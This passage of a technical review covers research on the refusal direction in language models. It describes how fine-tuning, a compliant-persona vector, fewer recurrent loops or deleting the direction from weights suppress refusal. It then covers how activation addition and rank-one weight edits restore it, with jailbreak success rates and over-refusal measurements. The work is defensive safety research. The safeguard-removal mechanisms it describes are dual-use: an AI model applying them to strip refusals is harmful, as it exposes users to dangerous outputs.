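Suppose fine-tuning raised a writing-style feature by 9 on one harmful prompt, lowered it by 9 on another, and removed 3 units of refusal from both. The largest component of the change would be style. Restoring everything except that component would bring back all the refusals, and restoring it alone would bring back none, even though all the lost refusal lay along one direction. The 68% in the last column for Llama's layer 26 could have come about this way. The cosine between the largest component and the original refusal direction would help show whether it did.

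The same doubt applies to the success on OLMo, since the direction that worked might have only a low cosine with the refusal direction. The test also used no harmless prompts. But it does show that the fine-tuned OLMo's upper layers produce refusals when one component of what fine-tuning removed from their input is restored.

### Suppressing refusal without fine-tuning

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, suppressed refusal in two intact models by adding a vector for a compliant persona. This vector is the mean activation under instructions to answer everything fully, minus the mean under instructions to withhold information. They added it at layer 20, then tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction before that layer, adding it after that layer, or removing the component along the persona vector. The table shows refusal rates on 313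 harmful prompts.

| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona vector at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona vector, refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona vector, refusal direction at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona vector, refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Persona vector, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
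| Persona vector, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona vector, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |
| Persona vector removed at layer 22, refusal direction at layer 14 | 31.9% | 69.3% |

Adding the refusal direction at early layers failed to restore refusal in either model. Adding it at later layers partly restored refusal in Llama and returned Qwen to its original refusal rate. This places the suppression between layers 14 and 22, consistent with where the persona vector was added. Zhong and Li conclude that the models still computed refusal but could no longer express it. If fine-tuning caused a similar suppression in late layers, adding the direction after those layers would restore refusal, but adding it before them would not.

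Adding the direction at layer 14 seems to have done damage of its own, which weakens the early failure as evidence. Llama refused 85.9% of the prompts when the persona vector was removed at layer 22, but only 31.9% when the refusal direction was also added early. Llama Guard rated 98.1% of the answers unsafe after early addition, but a GPT-4o judge found almost no harmful information in them. Zhong and Li accept that early addition may introduce a separate failure, and they base their main claim on removing the persona vector.

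The near-complete recovery at layer 20 was almost guaranteed, because the removal came immediately after the addition at the same layer. The 85.9% recovery at layer 22 is more informative, because two more layers had processed the persona vector.

The persona vector has a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so adding it lowers every prompt's projection onto that direction by the same amount. Adding the refusal direction late may partly just offset this shift, so the late recovery doesn't necessarily mean that an intact refusal signal was present but unexpressed.

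Late addition caused no refusals on 50 harmless prompts. This is encouraging, but the prompts were very easy, such as a question about the capital of France.

Some language models pass their activations through the same layers several times. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) found that reducing the number of passes removes refusal. When Ouro-1.4B-Thinking ran with fewer passes, adding the refusal direction raised refusal of harmful prompts from 32% to 91% and had a much smaller effect on harmless prompts. In two other Ouro models, it raised refusal of harmful and harmless prompts by similar amounts. The researchers treat these results as evidence that refusal is produced along the direction, but they don't treat adding the direction as a repair.

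How much refusal normally depends on the direction is also a poor predictor of whether adding it back will be selective. In Ouro-1.4B, removing the direction at full depth cut refusal from 95% to 13%, but adding it back wasn't selective. Adding it back was selective in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, where removing it had cut refusal only from 98% to 75%.

### Refusal in models that never had the safety training

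An older experiment shows that activation addition can work even when there is no earlier safety training to restore. In *InferAligner*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on finance, medicine and mathematics, one model each, with general conversations mixed in. They then added the refusal direction from Llama-2-7B-Chat to layers 12 to 23 at every token. Across the three models, ASR fell from 32–38% to zero on direct harmful requests and from 21–48% to at most 0.2% on jailbreaks.

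These models share their pretraining with the chat model but never went through its safety training. A vector from the chat model could still make them refuse, presumably by acting on features that both learned in pretraining or that these models learned from refusals in the conversation data. If adding the vector can produce refusal in a model that never had the chat model's refusal mechanism, then restoring refusal this way in a fine-tuned model is weak evidence that the mechanism survived.

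The method added the direction only when a separate check classified the prompt as harmful, so it left performance on harmless tasks unchanged. Wang and colleagues note that printing a fixed refusal whenever the check flags a prompt would have a similar effect. The zero ASR therefore partly measures how easily the models recognise harmful requests. *FineSteer* (2026) also restricts steering to selected prompts, because adding the refusal vector to every prompt makes the model refuse a large share of harmless ones. Selective steering makes sense for a defence, but it hides the over-refusal that an experiment on the refusal direction needs to measure.

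### What restored refusal proves

If adding the original direction makes a fine-tuned model refuse, the layers after the point of addition can still turn that direction into a refusal. This rules out a complete bypass in those layers, but there could still be a partial one, because adding a large amount of the direction can make up for a weaker response.

Restoring refusal by adding the direction back doesn't show that the model had lost signal along that direction, or that its own refusal mechanism works again. The fine-tuned model may refuse a harmful prompt because the added vector is large enough to trigger refusal whatever the request, as when the intact Gemma refused to discuss yoga in the experiments of Arditi and colleagues. Similarly, in the honesty experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, the steered model scored well above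 the original, so the vector did more than undo the fine-tuning.

The evidence is stronger if adding the direction restores refusal on harmful prompts while refusal stays rare on harmless ones. Because the same amount is added for both, the model must still distinguish them somewhere in its computation. But it may be distinguishing them by topic or wording, which models can do before any safety training.

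If adding the direction back doesn't restore refusal, the result is even less conclusive. The fine-tuned model could be bypassing the direction, but the experiment could also have used the wrong layer or token, or added the direction too weakly or so strongly that it disrupted the model. The original refusal signal could also have used several directions. Patching in the original model's full activations at the same layer helps distinguish some of these explanations. If that restores refusal and the single direction doesn't, the upper layers can still produce a refusal but need something the single direction didn't supply. This appears to be the case in Llama-3.1-8B.

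### Controls

The most important control is testing on harmless prompts. When Chhabra and colleagues applied activation addition to their five fine-tuned models, false refusals of ordinary instructions rose by 89 to 99 percentage points. The test should also include the safe prompts in XSTest, which are more likely than ordinary instructions to show over-refusal when a moderate amount of the direction is added.

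Adding a random direction of the same length at the same layers and tokens tests whether any disturbance of that size would produce apparent refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) includes this control in steering experiments on models before and after full fine-tuning. A search for refusal phrases can mistake a disturbed model's output for a refusal. Lee and colleagues found that 1,273 of the 28,417 answers they had counted as fluent refusals were degenerate text, and 90% of the degenerate answers came from a single control condition in their steering experiments.

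A random direction is a rather lenient comparison, though, because later layers probably respond only weakly to most random directions. The difference in means between two harmless topics would be a stricter test, because the model demonstrably uses the information in that direction.

Adding the fine-tuned model's own direction, u′, for comparison tests whether the original direction has any special role. In the *InferAligner* experiment, the chat model's direction reduced ASR effectively, but the domain models' own directions didn't, probably because they represented recognised harm or topic more than refusal. If both directions work equally well in a fine-tuned model, that is weak evidence about whether the refusal direction has rotated, because quite different vectors can have similar effects. Cheng and colleagues found that three steering vectors with cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 between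 them produced refusal through largely the same connections.

The last control is to add the direction at a range of strengths to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. Plotting refusal of harmful prompts against refusal of harmless prompts gives a curve for each model. If the fine-tuned model's curve passes through the original model's refusal rates with nothing added (for example, 92% on harmful prompts and almost zero on harmless ones), then an equal shift along the direction on all prompts is enough to explain the loss. If the curve never comes close to that point, as the rough calculation suggests for Qwen, then fine-tuning has also weakened the model's ability to refuse harmful requests selectively, and adding a fixed amount of the direction can't restore that ability.

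## Writing the original direction into the fine-tuned weights

A permanent change to the weights can strengthen the refusal direction without adding the same amount of it to every prompt. Chhabra and colleagues' version, SPECTRA, requires no training. In their five fine-tuned models, it made most attacks less successful and barely increased false refusals.

### How the edit works

A weight matrix multiplies its input, so it can't add a constant dose. But as Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, explain, a change to the matrix can amplify whatever it already writes along a direction. Let W be one of the fine-tuned model's matrices that write to the residual stream, and r₁ the original model's refusal direction. The simplest edit is

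W′ = W + α r₁r₁ᵀW

For an input x, the unedited matrix outputs h = Wx. The edit adds α times the projection of h onto r₁ to this output, so it has no effect when h has no component along r₁.

SPECTRA adds a projector, Π:

W′ = W + α r₁r₁ᵀΠW

To build Π, Chhabra and colleagues run the fine-tuned model on harmful prompts and record W's outputs at the response tokens. Singular value decomposition then finds a chosen number of perpendicular directions that capture as much of these outputs as possible. If these directions are the columns of U, then Π = UUᵀ, which keeps the part of an output in their span and discards the rest.

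Multiplying the edited matrix by x shows what the edit does:

W′x = Wx + α r₁r₁ᵀΠWx = h + βr₁, where β = α r₁ᵀΠh

So the edit is equivalent to activation addition with a strength, β, that depends on the prompt. Suppose r₁ is (0.8, 0.6), α is 0.5 and Π keeps only the first coordinate.

| | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Output h | (5, 1) | (0.5, 5) |
| Projection on r₁ | 4.6 | 3.4 |
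| Dose without Π | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Dose with Π | 2 | 0.2 |
| Output after the edit with Π | (6.6, 2.2) | (0.66, 5.12) |

In this example, Π removes most of the harmless prompt's dose, because that prompt's projection comes mainly from the second coordinate. The real projectors are probably less selective, because they kept between half and three quarters of the available dimensions and Chhabra and colleagues built them from harmful prompts alone. They would also keep any direction in which outputs are large for all prompts, harmful or not.

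Amplification could repair several kinds of damage. In the earlier two-dimensional example, doubling every projection would raise harmful prompts from 3 to 6 under shrinkage and from 2.8 to 5.6 under rotation, both above the threshold of 5, while harmless prompts would stay at 0. Under common shift, harmful prompts would also rise from 3 to 6, and harmless ones would move from −7 to −14. A factor above 2.5 would repair even the bypass. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence about which kind of damage occurred, though it suggests that the model still wrote something useful along the original direction.

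A real edit to the weights amplifies only what the edited matrices write to the residual stream. Zhu and Khalili (2026) point out in *WAQS* that the stream carries earlier layers' output forward without passing it through a weight matrix, so there are no weights there to change.

### The original direction against the re-estimated one

In the most relevant experiment, Chhabra and colleagues compared r₁ with r₂, the direction that the selection tests find in the fine-tuned model. They used the medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, in which the best layer had moved from 14 to 13. They edited one layer at a time, without Π, and kept α constant. GCG is the optimised-suffix attack.

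| Direction | Layer edited | GCG | Decoding attack, no chat template | Decoding attack, chat template | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31% | 18.4% | 1.4% | 0% |
| r₁ | 13 (new) | 4% | 10.8% | 2.8% | 0% |
| r₁ | 14 (old) | 20% | 11.6% | 3.2% | 1% |
| r₂ | 13 (new) | 25% | 16.4% | 2.0% | 0% |
| r₂ | 14 (old) | 27% | 18.6% | 1.8% | 1% |
| r₂ − r₁ | 13 (new) | 4% | 13.6% | 8.0% | 3% |
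| r₂ − r₁ | 14 (old) | 18% | 14.4% | 4.6% | 1% |

Writing in the original direction at the new layer worked best. The re-estimated direction had little effect at either layer. If the GCG figures come from 100 prompts, as the plain-request figures do, a fall from 31% to 25% could easily be due to chance.

Chhabra and colleagues found that both directions lost about a quarter of what the layer normally writes along them, so the size of the loss can't explain why r₁ works better. They attribute its advantage to selectivity at the last prompt token, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. After projection by Π, layer 13 wrote much more along r₁ for harmful prompts than for harmless ones at that token, but only slightly more along r₂. At the fifth-from-last token, where the selection tests had found r₂, there was almost no difference between harmful and harmless prompts along either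 direction.

This explanation is plausible, but it also makes the experiment a poor test of which direction the later layers respond to. The edit can fail with r₂ because layer 13 writes little useful signal along it at the last token. The later layers might still respond to r₂ if enough of it were present. Adding equal fixed amounts of r₁ and r₂ at that token would test this directly.

The row for r₂ − r₁ is less puzzling than it looks. Expanding its edit gives

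(r₂ − r₁)(r₂ − r₁)ᵀ = r₁r₁ᵀ + r₂r₂ᵀ − r₁r₂ᵀ − r₂r₁ᵀ

The first term is the same as in the edit with r₁, so it could explain the equally low GCG rate. A random direction of the same length would be a better control.

The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that the layers above 13 can still use the original direction to resist a jailbreak. This counts against a complete bypass in the medical model.

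### Five models and their settings

For the main results, Chhabra and colleagues used r₁ at the new layer in every model, although they had compared the options only in the medical Llama. The table shows the layer r₁ came from, the layer edited, and the values of α for the two kinds of matrix.

| Fine-tuned model | Layer r₁ came from | Layer edited | α, attention | α, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 14 | 13 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
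| Llama 2, law | 14 | 12 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2, finance | 14 | 12 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 31 | 21 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 31 | 31 | 0.01 | 0 |

In the medical Gemma, the edit wrote a direction from layer 31 into layer 21. This can work because what layer 21 adds stays in the running sum.

The values of α are surprisingly small. If r₁ had length 1, an α of 0.01 would increase what one attention block writes along r₁ by about 1%, which seems far too little to explain the large effects in Gemma. The formula probably uses the difference in means without scaling it to length 1, as the paper's notation suggests. The edit's real strength would then be α times the squared length of r₁, so the values in the table wouldn't be comparable between models. The comparison of r₁ with r₂ would also be uneven. For example, if r₂ were 20% shorter than r₁, its edit would be 36% weaker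 at the same α.

The next table shows ASR before and after the edit. GPTFuzz is the template attack, TAP is the rewriting attack, and the last column covers harmful requests from the model's own domain.

| Fine-tuned model | Plain requests | GCG | Decoding attack | GPTFuzz | TAP | Own domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 0 → 0% | 31 → 6% | 18.4 → 9.6% | 8.8 → 0% | 22 → 0% | 28.8 → 11.6% |
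| Llama 2, law | 0 → 0% | 66 → 43% | 29.6 → 23.2% | 15 → 13% | 58 → 0% | 17 → 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0 → 0% | 62 → 47% | 29 → 29% | 7.8 → 7.8% | 28 → 0% | 8.5 → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 1 → 0% | 36 → 0% | 9.4 → 5.6% | 68.6 → 7% | 36 → 0% | 20 → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21 → 0% | 66 → 1% | 49.2 → 16% | 64.7 → 0% | 8 → 10% | 71.8 → 7.0% |

All three Llama models already refused every plain request before the edit, so their results concern resistance to jailbreaks more than lost refusal. The finance Llama gained little except against TAP. Only the finance Gemma had become substantially less likely to refuse plain requests. The edit reduced its ASR from 21% to 0%, but also reduced its accuracy on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions from 91% to 86%.

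Chhabra and colleagues don't report the original models' scores on these tests, so we can't tell whether the edit restored the original level of safety, fell short of it or exceeded it. They also tuned α and the rank of Π separately for each model. If they chose these settings using the attacks in the table, the results will somewhat overstate how well the edit works.

It's also unclear how much Π contributes. In the medical Llama, the edit reduced GCG success to 4% without Π and 6% with it. Any benefit from Π would have to be fewer false refusals, but the paper doesn't report the false-refusal rate without it.

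### False refusals

On 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions, SPECTRA changed the false-refusal rate by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, averaging +0.2. Plain activation addition raised it by 94.0 points on average. This difference would be expected if harmless prompts produce little output along r₁, because SPECTRA's edit would then have little to amplify, while activation addition shifts their activations by the full amount.

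The gap probably overstates the practical difference. Chhabra and colleagues report false refusals for the rival methods but not their attack success rates, so the activation addition may have been much stronger than necessary. The Alpaca instructions are also an easier test than XSTest, and the harmless prompts used to compute the direction came from Alpaca too.

*Steer2Edit* (2026), one of the rivals, applies a more detailed form of the same idea to individual attention heads and MLP neurons. Sun, Yan and colleagues prove that, for an edit that writes along a direction v, the input pattern Wᵀv makes the added signal track the component's existing signal along v as closely as possible. The edit r₁r₁ᵀW has the same input pattern, with r₁ as v. Their method then reinforces components that usually write along v and suppresses those that write against it. In Chhabra and colleagues' comparison,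 it raised false refusals by 20.1 points, so following the existing signal doesn't guarantee selectivity.

In Llama-2-7B, Zhu and Khalili compared a constant dose with one that varies with the activation. With the varying dose, the attack success rate was 9% for GCG and 4.0% for TAP, compared with 10% and 7.8% for a constant difference in means. Both methods had a 1.0% rate for GPTFuzz. Varying the dose may therefore help more with the treatment of harmless prompts than with resistance to attacks.

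### ROSI

Arditi and colleagues had already shown that deleting the refusal direction from a model's weights removes refusal permanently. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, reversed this with a method called ROSI, short for rank-one safety injection. It changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + α ŝw̄ᵀ

where ŝ is the unit refusal direction and w̄ is the average of W's rows. The dose for an input x is α times w̄ᵀx, which is simply the average entry of the output Wx. In the numerical example, that average is 3 for the harmful prompt and 2.75 for the harmless one, so both would receive nearly the same dose. Nothing in the formula ties the dose to harm, and it could even be negative. This may be why ROSI raised false refusals by 7.5 points in Chhabra and colleagues' comparison.

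ROSI also makes intact chat models safer. In Yi-6B-Chat, it raised the share of harmful prompts that received a safe response, as judged by Llama Guard, from 81.3% to 99.5%, while compliance with harmless prompts fell from 99.6% to 97.7%. So if a fine-tuned model becomes safer after such an edit, that is not evidence that the edit restored something fine-tuning had removed.

The results for Dolphin models, whose makers deliberately trained them to ignore safety, are more informative about the direction itself. Abu Shairah and colleagues computed ŝ in these models either with or without a system prompt to reject harmful requests, and removed the prompt before testing. The table shows the share of harmful prompts with a safe outcome.

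| Dolphin model | Before | Direction computed with the safety prompt | Direction computed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5% | 46.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 50.0% | 86.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 47.8% |

Without the safety prompt, the edit made three of the four models less safe. This is good evidence that a difference in means can stop representing refusal once a model rarely refuses. Prompting the model to refuse while computing the direction seems to solve much of the problem, at least in models that still follow the prompt. Repeating the edit with the direction from a related safety-trained chat model would show whether the original direction works even better.

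### One adapter for a whole family of models

*Safety Direction Adapter* uses the same rule as SPECTRA without Π, but in every layer:

ΔW = λ v(vᵀW)

The researchers compute the direction v once from the original chat model and store the weight change as a rank-1 LoRA adapter, with B = √λ v and A = √λ vᵀW. Users can attach the adapter to any fine-tuned model from the same family and remove it later. The main version uses a separate direction for each layer and sets λ to 0.2 in the small models and 0.4 in the large ones.

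The table shows average scores out of 100, where higher is better. "Harmless" measures how often the model accepts harmless requests. The overall score also covers cyber misuse and general ability. The last column shows how much of the drop in overall score the adapter recovered.

| Family (fine-tuned models) | Safety: original | Safety: fine-tuned | Safety: adapter | Harmless: original | Harmless: fine-tuned | Harmless: adapter | Overall decline recovered |
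|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B (8) | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 55% |
| Qwen 1.7B (4) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 | 36% |
| Llama 8B (4) | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 31.3 | 26.9 | 10% |
| Qwen 27B (4) | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 33.5 | −11% |

In Llama 1B, the adapter recovered 173% of the lost safety, so the patched models were safer on average than the original. It also raised safety in the two families where fine-tuning hadn't lowered the average, and in the small original chat models. The adapter seems to push models towards refusal in general. In the two larger families, this made the models noticeably less likely to answer harmless requests.

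The trade-off is clearer in a stronger version that uses one direction for all layers and λ = 1. It raised safety in the Qwen 1.7B models by 12.2 points but lowered their acceptance of harmless requests from 26.3 to 4.6.

The choice of harmless prompts for computing v also affects how often the model accepts harmless requests. The main version used prompts that test over-refusal and general ability, and the adapter lowered the Vikhr-Instruct model's acceptance of harmless requests by 4.8 points. When Alpaca instructions replaced those prompts, acceptance rose by 1.2 points instead, and the safety gain didn't shrink.

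Applying the same adapter lowered the overall score of three of the eight Llama 1B models, and the cosine between the old and new refusal directions didn't reliably predict which models would benefit. Two of the largest gains were in models that probably don't descend from the chat model: Aegis-SFT-DPO (6.5 points) and Llama 1B before instruction tuning (6.1 points). As with activation addition, their gains don't require a surviving refusal mechanism.

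The measured safety gains also depend heavily on which model judges the answers. For Llama 1B, the majority vote of three language models gave a gain of 8.5 points. When the three judges' votes were scored separately, on a slightly smaller set of checkpoints, one gave a gain of 12.1 points and the other two each gave a loss of 0.1. The researchers treat the sizes of the gains as rough indications. They did not test optimised jailbreaks such as GCG.

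In Llama 1B, they also compared the adapter with RESTA, which adds the full set of weight differences between a safety-trained model and a deliberately unaligned copy. Both raised the overall score by 2.3 points, although the adapter changes only a single direction per layer and RESTA makes a much larger change to the weights. The adapter improved safety more (8.5 points against 5.9), while RESTA slightly increased acceptance of harmless requests.

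### Further fine-tuning after the edit

A repair written into the weights could wear off if someone fine-tunes the model again. Glass and colleagues studied whether the opposite edit wears off. They removed or weakened the refusal direction in the weights of five chat models, and the average refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on general instruction data, about 0.1% of which was refusals, and the rate rose to 61%.

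Yet training restored only 0.4% of what the edit had removed from the weights along the direction. Glass and colleagues conclude that the models recovered refusal by working around the edit, which fits evidence that refusal can use more than one direction. But their measure covers everything the matrices write along the direction, and much of that may have little to do with refusal, so a small change in the right place could still have helped restore it.

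They also amplified a direction for brief answers, which is closer to what SPECTRA does for refusal. After the same fine-tuning, the effect survived fully in three Llama models, but only 29% of it remained in Qwen3-14B and none in SOLAR-10.7B. A repaired model could likewise stop refusing again while the amplified refusal direction remains in its weights, so anyone who fine-tunes it would need to test whether it still refuses.
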